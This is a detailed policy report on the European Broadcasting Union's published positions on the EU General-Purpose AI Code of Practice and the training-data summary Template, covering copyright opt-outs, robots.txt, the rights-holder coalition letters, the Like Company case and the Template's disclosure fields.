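# The European Broadcasting Union and the Criticism of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

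## The EBU's position and the EU rules at issue

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary text that developers of large AI models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Two weeks later, it issued a companion form, the Template, which every such developer must use to publish a summary of its models' training material. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act calls a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market a "provider".

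Organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers criticised both the draft and final versions of the two documents as too weak on copyright and transparency. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of public service broadcasters in Europe and nearby countries, has a similar position. It wants media organisations to decide whether and how AI companies use their content. But the EBU did not sign the best-known protests, and readers can easily credit it with arguments it never made in public.

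The EBU was founded in 1950 and is based near Geneva. According to the EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025), it had 113 member organisations in 56 countries in May 2025, plus 31 associates on other continents. The members run nearly 2,000 television, radio and online services and reach more than a billion people.

The EBU describes these broadcasters on its copyright page as "both copyright holders and copyright users". They invest €20 billion a year in original European content and own the copyright in much of their own journalism. They also have a related right in their broadcasts, which lets them object when someone copies a recording of a transmission, whoever wrote the programme. But they license music, films and sport from others. Composers, screenwriters and actors often keep rights in programmes that a broadcaster commissioned, so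 a public broadcaster cannot always authorise AI training on its whole archive.

EBU members also use AI to translate news, generate subtitles, tag archive footage and recommend programmes. *European Broadcasting Union*, a profile by the internet policy observatory Digital Watch, mentions an "AI Sandbox" in which the EBU helps members build tools on open-source models. Public broadcasters therefore have some interest in good models being available in Europe, which may matter less to a record label or a novelists' union.

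### The text and data mining exception and Article 53

Training a model involves copying large amounts of text, sound and images, and under EU law copying a protected work requires the owner's permission unless an exception applies. The 2019 Copyright Directive created two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines broadly as automated analysis of digital material to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers anyone, including commercial AI developers, and most of the argument about training concerns Article 4.

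The Article 4 exception applies only if the miner has lawful access to the work and keeps the copies no longer than the mining requires. It does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", which for material on the open web means something like a machine-readable notice. Lawyers call this notice a rights reservation, but it is more commonly known as an opt-out. The most familiar tool for it is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages automated crawlers may not visit. Whether robots.txt is good enough became one of the main disputes over the Code.

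Broadcasters in effect allow text and data mining of their content unless they opt out. Opting out gives them a legal right, but they usually cannot find out whether a given company respected it, and the opt-out comes too late for material that a developer has already copied and trained on.

It is not settled whether Article 4 covers the training of generative models. EU lawmakers evidently assumed that it does, since they built one of the AI Act's duties around the opt-out. Many rights holders are more guarded. The first case on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's Court of Justice is *Like Company*. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) records that Advocate General Szpunar delivered an opinion in the case on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General advises the judges but does not bind them. The Commission has meanwhile been asking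 whether copyright rules need to change. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation in September 2026 that covers the use of protected content in AI.

Article 53(1) of the AI Act adds two duties for providers. Under point (c), a provider must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the Directive, using state-of-the-art technology where needed. Under point (d), it must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, following a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers.

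A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, gives guidance on how detailed the summary of training data should be. The European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), a set of slides for stakeholders, quotes the recital as saying that the summary should be comprehensive in scope "rather than technically detailed". The recital also says that the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. Given that purpose, rights holders expect to learn whether a company used a particular work, while providers take the words about technical detail to mean that they can describe their sources in general terms. Much of the later dispute over the Template stems from this recital.

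Neither duty changes who needs permission to use copyrighted work, and Article 53 contains no right to payment. It offers broadcasters a company policy on opt-outs and some information about training data, but how much these help depends on the underlying copyright law. This limited what any code of practice could have given the creative sector, because a code under the AI Act can explain how to comply with copyright law but cannot change it.

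### Who wrote the Code and the Template

The Code is based on Article 56 of the Act, under which the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice. A provider that signs can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards exist. A provider that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 53 and show by other means that it does.

Lacourt (2024) reports in *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office appointed independent experts to draft the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and that the drafting opened with a plenary on 30 September 2024. The first draft followed on 14 November. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the experts drew on a public consultation and a workshop with model providers, and participants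 had two weeks, until 28 November, to comment. The second draft came in December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. The Commission had planned to present the final text in May but missed that date by about two months.

Two law professors, Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), were responsible for the copyright part of the code. They signed the final Copyright Chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as co-chair and vice-chair of the first working group. The introductory note to the copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) ties its measures to the copyright policy in Article 53(1)(c) and presents the draft as simpler and clearer than the first two. The critics thought the simplification had weakened it.

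In a closing message to participants, which the picture agencies' association CEPIC passed on, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders and more than 1,600 feedback responses across the three drafts. Rights holders' organisations took part, and they were later angry partly because they had sent detailed comments and could see how few were adopted.

The AI Office developed the Template in parallel with the Code, according to the European Commission's page on the drafting, and took input from a separate consultation. It presented its approach to the copyright working group on 17 January 2025, and the Commission published the final version on 24 July. Complaints about the Template therefore concern the Commission's own work, which every provider has to use, whereas the Code is a voluntary text written by outside experts. On 18 July, the Commission also issued guidelines on which models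 and companies the rules cover. The obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025.

### What the EBU has said

The EBU was already discussing AI and copyright in May 2021, when it replied to a survey ordered by the Commission (*European Broadcasting Union's reply to the survey*, 2021). Training on broadcasters' material became a separate question two years later. *AI & Copyright* (2023), the EBU's notice for a members' meeting in May 2023, described the meeting's aim as a "first discussion" of public service media's position on the use of their content to train systems like ChatGPT.

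The EBU had published its view by October 2023, when the AI Act was in its last round of negotiations. The EBU's *AI Act* (2023) described a dilemma for media organisations. If they let AI companies train on their content, they may improve the answers citizens get, and may stay findable if the chatbot links to its source. But if assistants become the usual way to get information, they lose audiences and revenue to a product they helped to build. Some public and private media had already blocked ChatGPT's crawler. The EBU complained that OpenAI had stopped naming its training datasets since GPT-4, so broadcasters could not assess whether their content was among them. The European Parliament had proposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training data, and the EBU offered to help make that duty "actionable and practical". This is its clearest published statement on what became the public summary,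 and it predates the first draft of the Code by more than a year.

The EBU then welcomed the Act twice. On 31 January 2024, shortly before a vote in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, the EBU (2024) called the compromise a first step towards a more balanced relationship between AI systems and content providers, and asked the EU to assess generative AI's effect on the media. When the Act was officially published on 12 July, Wouter Gekiere, head of the EBU's Brussels office, welcomed it more warmly, saying in the EBU (2024) release that it requires providers "to disclose the data used to train their models". This was a generous reading, because the Act requires only a summary about the data. A broadcaster that took Gekiere's wording literally would have found any template disappointing.

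Between the two welcomes, the EBU worked out what it wanted from AI companies. In March 2024, the EBU (2024) responded to a Commission consultation on competition in generative AI, describing how platforms with AI assistants could become the place where people get all their media. The documents of the EBU's *71st Legal and Policy Committee meeting* (2024) list the "final approval" of a joint AI paper on the May agenda of the committee, which can adopt official positions. This was probably the strategic paper on generative AI that the EBU (2024) released on 11 June. The EBU's news, technology, digital, and legal and policy communities contributed to it. Eric Scherer of France Télévisions, who chaired the EBU's news committee, said that it included "some red lines".

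The paper groups the EBU's demands under data use, source attribution and display, and prominence and verification, and Digital Watch describes what they involve. On data use, the EBU says media organisations must keep control over whether and how their content trains AI models, which includes negotiating conditions, knowing what providers do with the material, and getting paid. On attribution, it says a chatbot that draws on a broadcaster's report should credit it and link to the original. The third group covers making trustworthy media easy to find and building tools to verify content, such as C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a media file came from. Only the data use demands have much to do with copyright in training data, while the others concern what happens to journalism after a model has taken it in.

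At a broadcasting trade show in Amsterdam in September 2024, François Lavoir, the EBU's senior EU policy adviser, said, "We want to keep control" (IBC, 2024). He explained that an opt-out alone does not provide this control, because a media organisation must first find out which companies are using its material. A broadcaster with the power to say yes or no can then negotiate remuneration. This is a little loose legally, since a machine-readable reservation can address every crawler at once without naming any. But the point about bargaining seems right, because a broadcaster has little leverage if nobody can check whether its refusal is respected. The public summary is the one part of the AI Act that could help with that check.

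The EBU took a further step on 5 May 2025, together with WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers. Their initiative, *News Integrity in the Age of AI*, consists of five principles:

1. AI models and tools must use news content only with the authorisation of its originator.
2. Third parties that benefit from up-to-date, high-quality news must fairly recognise its value.
3. The original source behind AI-generated material must be apparent and accessible to citizens.
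4. AI tools stand to gain from the plurality of the news media.
5. Technology companies should enter a formal dialogue with news organisations on standards of safety, accuracy and transparency.

The EBU said that broadcasters' unions in North America and the Asia-Pacific region, an alliance of Latin American television stations, and the magazine association FIPP had endorsed them.

The first principle goes further than EU law. Article 4 lets a developer mine lawfully accessible news unless the publisher has objected, while the principle requires the publisher's prior consent. The principle also covers "tools", so it applies to chatbots that retrieve current news as well as to models trained on older news. One could reconcile the two rules by arguing that a well-functioning opt-out amounts to a consent rule for anyone who uses it, and Lavoir's remarks in Amsterdam suggest this view. But unlike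 the Directive, the principle would also protect a small broadcaster that has never configured its website to opt out.

The press release describes the principles as the basis for a "joint code of practice", which is easy to confuse with the EU Code but has nothing to do with it. The EBU and WAN-IFRA were proposing a worldwide agreement between news organisations and technology companies, limited to news and with no basis in statute. In the preface to its annual News Report, the EBU (2025) describes a code of good practice that its news community had prepared, at the Executive Board's request, to submit "to the major AI platforms". The timing adds to the confusion, because the Commission had also meant to finish its own Code in May 2025.

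Since then, the EBU's public campaign has focused more on what AI systems do with news. At a side event of a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026, it called for measures including enforceable accountability from AI companies for the accuracy of AI-generated news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites in support an October 2025 study by the EBU and the BBC, in which 45 per cent of the AI assistants' answers had a significant problem and 31 per cent had sourcing problems.

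### Who signed the protests

Most of the published criticism appears in four coalition texts from 2025. The earliest is a letter of 27 January to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for digital policy. Kroet's *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says* (2025) reports that 15 organisations were behind it, but the letter lists 16. The *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025) followed on 28 March. On 12 May, Creativity Works!, a standing coalition that includes film studios, booksellers, football leagues and commercial broadcasters, sent the EU's legislators *Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns* (2025). The *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) came out on 30 July, six days after the Template.

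| Date in 2025 | Text | Target | Signatories | Did the EBU sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Letter to Executive Vice-President Virkkunen | Second draft of the Code; the AI Office's plan for the Template | 16 organisations, mainly of publishers, producers and the music industry | No |
| 28 March | *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* | Third draft of the Code | 39 organisations, now including authors, performers and journalists | No |
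| 12 May | Letter from Creativity Works! | Third draft of the Code; draft Template | The coalition's secretariat, for 18 listed members | No, and it is not a listed member |
| 30 July | *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* | Final Code, guidelines and Template | 40 organisations | No |

The January, March and July texts come from essentially the same group, which grew over time. All 16 January signatories signed again in March, with 23 others, and the July list is the March list plus an alliance of music managers. The May letter comes from a partly different group that includes the Association of Commercial Television and Video on Demand Services in Europe (ACT) and VAUNET, the German association of private media, so commercial broadcasters protested against the third draft through their associations. The European Federation of Journalists' *AI Code of Practice* (2025)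 reproduces a separate letter on the second draft from authors' and performers' organisations. They wrote as representatives of creative workers, whom the EBU does not represent.

Searches found no other public text on the Code or the Template that the EBU wrote or signed, including consultation responses. The EBU does appear to have discussed them internally. The page for a September 2025 meeting of its copyright experts, *Intellectual Property Group* (2025), links to the final Code, the guidelines and the Template, and lists a presentation that only members can open. The EBU may also have commented privately during the drafting, as hundreds of organisations did.

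The EBU is absent from the lists, although it has signed a similar letter about another part of the AI Act. In June 2026 it wrote to Virkkunen jointly with ACT, VAUNET and other commercial media bodies about the duty in Article 50 to label deepfakes. The signatories argued that the Commission's draft guidelines stretched this duty to cover harmless content (EBU, *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations*, 2026). The public record does not show why the EBU did not do the same over the Code, so any explanation is a guess. Perhaps it preferred to deal with the technology companies directly, as the May 2025 principles suggest, or perhaps its members, who pay for other people's rights as well as owning their own, could not agree on a position. Its silence does not imply that it was content with the result.

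The coalitions asked for several things that the EBU also asks for under its own name. The closest match is prior authorisation, which the March signatories called a basic principle of copyright law and which is the first of the EBU's five principles. The next closest is transparency. In May, Creativity Works! objected that the draft Template would not let rights holders assess whether a company had trained on their content, a problem the EBU had described in October 2023. The coalitions and the EBU also both want AI companies to negotiate and pay for licences.

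The EBU's published positions match the coalitions' only at the level of principle. The EBU has published nothing that corresponds to the coalitions' detailed objections to the reliance on robots.txt, wording such as "reasonable efforts", the handling of pirate sites and third-party datasets, and the thresholds in the draft Template. Conversely, the four coalition texts do not include the EBU's demands that chatbots credit their sources and that trustworthy media stay easy to find. The March signatories also declared that "No Code would be better" than the third draft, and nothing in the EBU's public record shows whether it would have agreed.

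## The copyright commitments: lawful access and opting out

The experts who drafted the Code rewrote its copyright section several times, so the protests concern different versions. The January letter criticized the second draft, and the March statement criticized the third. The final text of July 2025 is firmer than either draft on some points and weaker on others. The drafters removed one commitment that rights holders had wanted them to strengthen.

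### Lawful access

The text and data mining exception requires lawful access to a work, but according to the January letter, the second draft committed providers only to "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaced this with two measures for web crawling. Signatories would not circumvent technical barriers such as paywalls, and would make "reasonable efforts" to keep their crawlers off "piracy domains". A site counted as a piracy domain only if it offered infringing content on a commercial scale, it had no substantial legitimate use, and a court or public authority in the European Economic Area had recognised it as such.

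The March signatories' *Joint statement on the third draft*, hosted by the academic publishers' association STM, objects that a provider could follow both measures and still train on works it had no right to copy. A provider can use the exception only if it has lawful access, and pirated copies also circulate on sites that have no paywall and appear on no official list.

The argument works if a copy uploaded without permission can never give lawful access, which is open to doubt. *Text and Data Mining for AI Training*, a briefing by the law firm Hannes Snellman, includes "content freely available online" in its account of lawful access, and a pirated film on an open page is freely available in the ordinary sense. There is also a practical case for official lists, because a crawler cannot determine who owns every video it finds, but its operator can check a list.

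The final Copyright Chapter keeps the lists of infringing websites but drops the "reasonable efforts" wording and the test that a site has no substantial legitimate use. Signatories commit to exclude websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. These changes tighten the commitment, but it still doesn't address pirated copies on unlisted sites.

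### Whether reasonable efforts can be enough

Both coalitions disliked every provision that required providers only to make an effort. Copyright liability does not normally depend on how hard someone tried to avoid infringing, and the AI Act requires providers to have a policy to comply with copyright law. The coalitions concluded that a code that accepts reasonable efforts sets a lower standard than the law it implements. The January signatories feared that providers could even be "wrongly exonerated" from liability.

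The chairs answered this last point in their note to the third draft, explaining that the section is without prejudice to the application and enforcement of copyright law, and a recital repeats this. A voluntary code cannot amend a directive, so a signatory that tries hard to comply but still copies unlawfully remains liable to the copyright owner. Moreover, Article 53 requires a policy, which consists of steps that a company takes, and some of those steps will naturally be efforts.

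A more modest version of the objection still holds. If the Code requires less than copyright law does, rights holders have to enforce the difference themselves by going to court with evidence of copying, which is hard to get.

The January letter similarly objected to concessions for small companies, which are not exempt from copyright law. The third draft kept a recital saying that compliance should be proportionate to a provider's size and capacities. The same reply applies, because the Code's paperwork requirements don't change a small developer's copyright liability.

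### robots.txt and other ways to opt out

The dispute over robots.txt was the most technical and probably the most important. The January signatories complained that the second draft favoured robots.txt over other ways of reserving rights. Under the third draft, signatories of the code would use crawlers that follow robots.txt, but would only make "best efforts" to comply with other machine-readable protocols. Those protocols had to either come out of a cross-industry standards process or be state of the art, widely adopted by rights holders and generally agreed in discussions at EU level.

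The coalitions pointed out that the Copyright Directive lets owners reserve their rights in any appropriate manner and does not prescribe a technology. They argued that an owner's choice of another method means little if providers must fully respect only one. They also thought robots.txt was a poor tool because a site has to name each crawler it wants to block, and the file does not work for all rights holders.

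The underlying problem is that robots.txt applies to a web address rather than to a copyrighted work. A composer whose music is on a streaming platform has no say over that platform's robots.txt. Although COMMUNIA campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, it agreed with the record labels on this point. Its *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* describes the file as unsuitable for content distributed through third-party platforms, such as music and audiovisual works.

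According to COMMUNIA, the chair replied throughout the drafting that the Code could demand full compliance only with robots.txt, because it was the only international standard available. The third draft also stated that copyright owners kept their right to opt out by other means. A company cannot reliably obey a signal that its crawler has no agreed way to read. That reasoning supports making the duty conditional on a standard, which the draft had already done, but it does not explain why companies should only have to make best efforts to follow even a recognised standard.

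The final Code removed the "best efforts" wording. Signatories now commit to comply with other protocols once a standards organisation has adopted them, or once they are widely used and generally agreed at EU level. COMMUNIA welcomed this as a response to its calls. The coalitions' claim that only robots.txt was mandatory was a fair reading of the third draft, but it is wrong about the final text. The change makes little practical difference until another protocol meets one of these conditions.

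Copyright law may already require developers to respect more kinds of opt-out than the Code does. *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft* (April 2025), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, mentions a German court that accepted any machine-readable declaration as an opt-out, including one in natural language. If that is right, a sentence in a website's terms of use could bind a developer under copyright law, even though the Code does not specifically require the developer's crawler to look for it.

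### Datasets that someone else collected

Developers also train on datasets that other organisations compiled. Under the second draft, they had to make reasonable and proportionate efforts to obtain assurances from the compilers. The January signatories called such assurances "flimsy warranties" and noted that a compiler might be based where nobody could enforce EU rules.

The third draft required less of a signatory to the code, who would make reasonable efforts to find out whether the compiler's crawlers had followed robots.txt, for example by reading the compiler's website or asking the compiler. The draft expressly ruled out any duty to check individual works. The March signatories said this would eliminate meaningful due diligence and could steer providers towards infringement.

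The drafters then deleted the measure. COMMUNIA reports that the chair had told the last plenary the measure might be dropped because every category of stakeholder had criticised it. Rights holders had asked for a stronger check. The deletion does not make an infringing dataset lawful, and signatories must still have a copyright policy, but they no longer specifically commit to asking where such data came from.

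### A reposted documentary

Suppose a public broadcaster uses robots.txt to block every AI crawler it knows of. A viewer then reposts one of its documentaries on a website the broadcaster does not control. A crawler that reaches the repost reads that website's robots.txt, which allows crawling. The AI provider's obligations to the broadcaster under the Code depend on where it got the copy.

| Source of the copy | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
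|---|---|---|---|
| A website on an official piracy list | Reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure lawful access | Reasonable efforts to exclude the website | Exclude the website |
| An ordinary video or fan website | The same general duty of effort | Respect that website's paywall and robots.txt; best efforts to follow a recognised opt-out in the file | Respect that website's paywall and robots.txt; follow a recognised opt-out in the file |
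| A third party's dataset | Reasonable and proportionate efforts to obtain assurances | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the compiler's crawler followed robots.txt | No specific check |

A video is hard to protect once a viewer uploads it to an ordinary website, because the broadcaster's own robots.txt has no effect there under any version. An opt-out in the video file's metadata could help, but only if the protocol is recognised and the viewer's upload preserves the metadata, which a screen recording would not.

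The deleted dataset check would not have helped this broadcaster much either, so in this case the coalitions were right that the check was weak. A compiler could truthfully answer that its crawler had obeyed robots.txt on the fan website, and the documentary would still be in the dataset.

The broadcaster could still sue for copyright infringement, but it would first have to discover that the provider had used the documentary. It could then argue that an unauthorised upload does not give lawful access, and that the broadcaster had reserved its rights on its own website.

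### Infringing outputs, complaints and published policies

The Code also covers what models produce. COMMUNIA says an early proposal would in effect have required AI systems to filter their outputs, which it saw as a risk to fundamental rights. The second draft dropped that proposal but still included a measure meant to prevent the models themselves from producing outputs too similar to protected works, and COMMUNIA continued to object. The third draft addressed memorisation, in which a model stores training material closely enough to reproduce it. Signatories would make reasonable efforts to limit memorisation that led a model to infringe copyright repeatedly.

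The chair later doubted that approach because memorisation is a technical term with no legal definition. The final Code instead requires "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing protected training content. This change helped rights holders because the commitment no longer depends on reasonable efforts or repeated infringement. Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms, but providers of open-source models need only warn users in the documentation.

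The complaints channel also improved. Under the third draft, a signatory had to name a contact point and let rights holders submit complaints about breaches of the Code, but it did not have to resolve them. The March signatories called this an "empty gesture", with some justification. In the final chapter, signatories commit to act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats an earlier one they have answered. A complaint must still concern the Code, so if a signatory copied a broadcaster's documentary from an unlisted fan website, the broadcaster might have no grounds for a complaint.

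The third draft gave rights holders weaker commitments on public disclosure. COMMUNIA records that earlier wording committed providers to be publicly transparent about their copyright policy and how they comply with opt-outs. The third draft only encouraged them to publish a summary of the policy. It also called for "reasonable measures" to let affected rights holders find out about a provider's crawlers and how it handles opt-outs.

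The draft suggested publishing the crawler information and offering a web feed of updates, so the March signatories exaggerated when they said it had removed the transparency requirements "entirely". But COMMUNIA, which thinks the final version kept the same approach, calls it a missed opportunity. That criticism seems fair, because publishing a policy reveals no training data, and the usual worry about trade secrets is therefore weaker here than for the public summary.

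### The complaint that the Code asks too much

Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, criticised the same draft for restricting training too much. *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright* (2025) accepts the rules on lawful access and on reproducing protected content in outputs, but objects to the opt-outs, which it says covered 25 to 30 per cent of online content by March 2025 and were increasing. It argues that developers must either lose that material, which makes their models worse, or negotiate with millions of owners, which only the largest companies could afford.

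The point about transaction costs is a serious problem for the coalitions, which present licensing as the solution. A large broadcaster may get a deal with an AI company, but a local radio station's archive may be worth less than the cost of negotiating over it. Bruegel's claim that training alone does not harm owners' economic interests is weaker. Since 2023, the EBU has worried that assistants built on its members' journalism will take their audiences. Bruegel would treat that as a problem with outputs, but a broadcaster that cannot refuse training has less leverage when it negotiates over outputs.

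Bruegel also objected to a measure on search engines, which it read as requiring developers to keep opted-out content findable. The third draft only encouraged this. The measure is one of the more useful parts of the section for broadcasters, because a company that runs both a search engine and an AI model could otherwise make them choose between opting out and appearing in search results.

After the final Code came out, Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) said most large developers were willing to sign because of vague wording and a "subtle weakening" of copyright enforcement. The paper said muddling through might be the only feasible option in the short run, but argued for a broader exception that would let models learn from all legally accessible content. The coalitions also thought enforcement had been weakened, but they wanted stricter rules.

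### The search for agreed opt-out protocols

The final Code left the question of which opt-outs count besides robots.txt to later talks. The Commission consulted on this from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. It planned to publish a list of generally agreed solutions and review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025). The performers' organisation AEPO-ARTIS noted that signatories would automatically have to comply with anything on the list, but warned against using the list to narrow obligations that were "already limited".

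The consultation examined seven protocols and found strong disagreement, according to CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*. CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) describes the workshop that followed on 2 June 2026 as a step in a continuing discussion. De Champris (2026), giving a technology industry view in *Copyright & AI*, is more critical. He says that participants of all kinds disagreed, that the Commission postponed a second workshop, and that it had excluded technology trade associations. He considers none of the seven protocols fit for purpose.

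De Champris's main technical objection is that file metadata can be altered, is routinely stripped out and cannot reliably show who owns the work. The objection is sound and applies to the reposted documentary. But robots.txt does not protect the documentary at all, so the weakness of metadata is a poor reason to rely on robots.txt alone.

A registry of opt-outs might work better. The European Commission says in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) that it is finalising a study of one based on digital fingerprints, which are computed from the content itself. A developer could then recognise any copy of the documentary it found, even one without metadata. Creative Commons, which promotes open licensing, also proposes an EU registry. It complains in *Key Issues* (19 October 2026) that there is still no agreed standard and that existing tools such as robots.txt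 are not respected.

In late October 2026 Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a robots.txt signal that tells all crawlers not to use a website for AI training. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) explains that the signal is one Anthropic employee's proposal and has no formal status at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets such standards. But the four companies have promised to support it by 2027, and she thinks it could become the standard in practice.

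The signal would resolve one of the January letter's complaints, because a broadcaster would no longer have to keep a list of crawlers to block. But it would apply only to the broadcaster's own website. Cooper also points out that it does not cover search or the live retrieval of pages by chatbots, and much of the dispute over news is now about retrieval.

### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice has yet to rule on AI training. *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25) began when a Hungarian website operator accused Google of using its articles to train the Gemini chatbot's models and of reproducing them in answers. The Court's press release of 3 November, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises Advocate General Szpunar's advice. He considers the questions about training inadmissible because there is no evidence that Google trained on these articles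 and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. But he adds that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works.

This is a tentative setback for the coalitions, who wrote of the exceptions "if they apply". Szpunar (2026) warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. If the judges follow him on admissibility, they may not rule on training.

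His reported view of the limits is more mixed. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar says developers may not take material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or circumvent technical protection. This is close to the Code's approach, although a site can be obviously illegal before any court has listed it. He accepts robots.txt as a valid opt-out and thinks terms of use may also suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. This would support the coalitions' claim that more than one way of opting out is legally valid, and the range of valid opt-outs would grow as crawlers improved.

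The rest of the opinion concerns chatbots that retrieve live articles. Szpunar thinks they can infringe the press publishers' right if they get around a barrier such as a paywall, or if an answer copies an article's expression so closely that the user no longer needs the original. Facts remain free to use. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that openly accessible articles come with implied permission. Rijo also reports that Szpunar doubted that Like Company's example, an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, met the test.

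The right covers publications made up mainly of journalistic writing, so it may protect a public broadcaster's news website but probably not its television programmes. The judges have begun deliberating but have not yet ruled.

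## The public summary of training data

The public summary is supposed to help a broadcaster find out whether a provider copied its material. The Act requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed" but does not define the phrase. Recital 107 recommends broad scope over technical detail and mentions the need to protect trade secrets. Its examples of suitable content are a list of the main datasets and a narrative description of other sources.

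The European Commission set out its interpretation in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), asking for specifics only where people need them to exercise their rights meaningfully. By that standard, whether a summary is detailed enough depends on what a rights holder can do with it.

The Template applies to providers whether or not they have signed the Code. It also applies to providers of open-source models, whom the Act exempts from some other duties. The summary covers all stages of training, but providers don't have to report articles that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless they also use those articles to train the model. Much of what the EBU now campaigns about, such as how assistants use current news, therefore falls outside the summary. Providers must publish the summary by the time they place a model on the EU market,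 but they have until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

### From the January outline to the final Template

The outline that the European AI Office presented on 17 January 2025 covers the same kinds of sources as the final Template, but the amount of detail differs. Both documents use "modality" to mean a type of data, such as text, images, audio or video.

| Field | Outline, 17 January 2025 | Template, 24 July 2025 |
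|---|---|---|
| Data types and sizes | A figure for each modality; a checklist of content types that includes news, documentaries and radio shows | One of three size bands for each modality; a general description of the content |
| Public datasets | Total size and number; names of datasets above 5% of all data in this category | Names of datasets above 3% of the public data in any one modality; a general description of the rest |
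| Licensed data | Total size for each modality | Whether licences exist, and for which modalities |
| Other private datasets | Total size and number; names or descriptions of those above 5% | Names of the main datasets if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Size, dates, crawlers and targeted content; top 10% of domains for each modality | Dates, crawlers and a description of the content; top 10% of all domains by size of content |
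| User data | Size for each modality; a list of the services it came from | Whether the provider used it, which modalities, and a general description of the services |
| Synthetic data | Size for each modality; name of the AI model that generated it | Modalities; names of models on the market; information about any others |

Most of these changes reduce what a rights holder can learn. The middle band for text runs from one billion to 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so one model in the band may have used 10,000 times as much text as another. Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset of published summaries, places Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark in the top band, which has no upper limit. In a comparison of 11 entries, Maynard found xAI's Grok 4.5 in the same band as an open model with only three billion parameters.

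The rule on public datasets became stricter, however. The threshold fell from 5 to 3 per cent and now applies to each modality separately, so a provider must name an important audio collection even if it is tiny compared with the text data.

Licensed data lost the most detail. The Commission reasons that rights holders are parties to the licences and already know about them. This reasoning works for a broadcaster that licenses its own journalism, but less well for a screenwriter who kept rights in a drama the broadcaster licensed, because the screenwriter may never have seen the contract.

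### Can a rights holder enforce anything with it?

The day after the Template came out, *EWC's Position on the GPAI Code of Practice and the Template* (European Writers' Council, 2025) argued that the Template "actively prevents the enforcement of rights for individual works" because it does not require companies to document individual titles. Five days later, the *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* rejected any claim that the Template would provide "sufficient" transparency about most of the works used in training. The reasoning is that copyright owners can enforce their rights only if they know a company used their work, and the Template provides only categories and a partial list of websites.

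An owner must eventually identify the work, since no court will find infringement of an unspecified one. But under the recital, the summary is only meant to "facilitate" enforcement, and an owner can begin without identifying the work. The Commission points to Article 8 of the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, which provides a right to information in infringement cases. A broadcaster that finds its own website on a provider's list has a good reason to investigate, since it owns much of the journalism there. A novelist whose book circulates on other people's websites would learn much less from the same list.

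An owner who suspects unauthorised use may learn little by asking the provider directly. *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation* (Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal, 2024), written for the French copyright council (CSPLA), describes evidence that providers respond by asking the owner to name the content and the source it came from, which the owner doesn't know.

The Commission agrees that the Template doesn't cover individual works. In its view, listing them would go beyond the "summary" that the Act requires. For websites below the threshold, it recommends that providers tell owners on request whether they used content from a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

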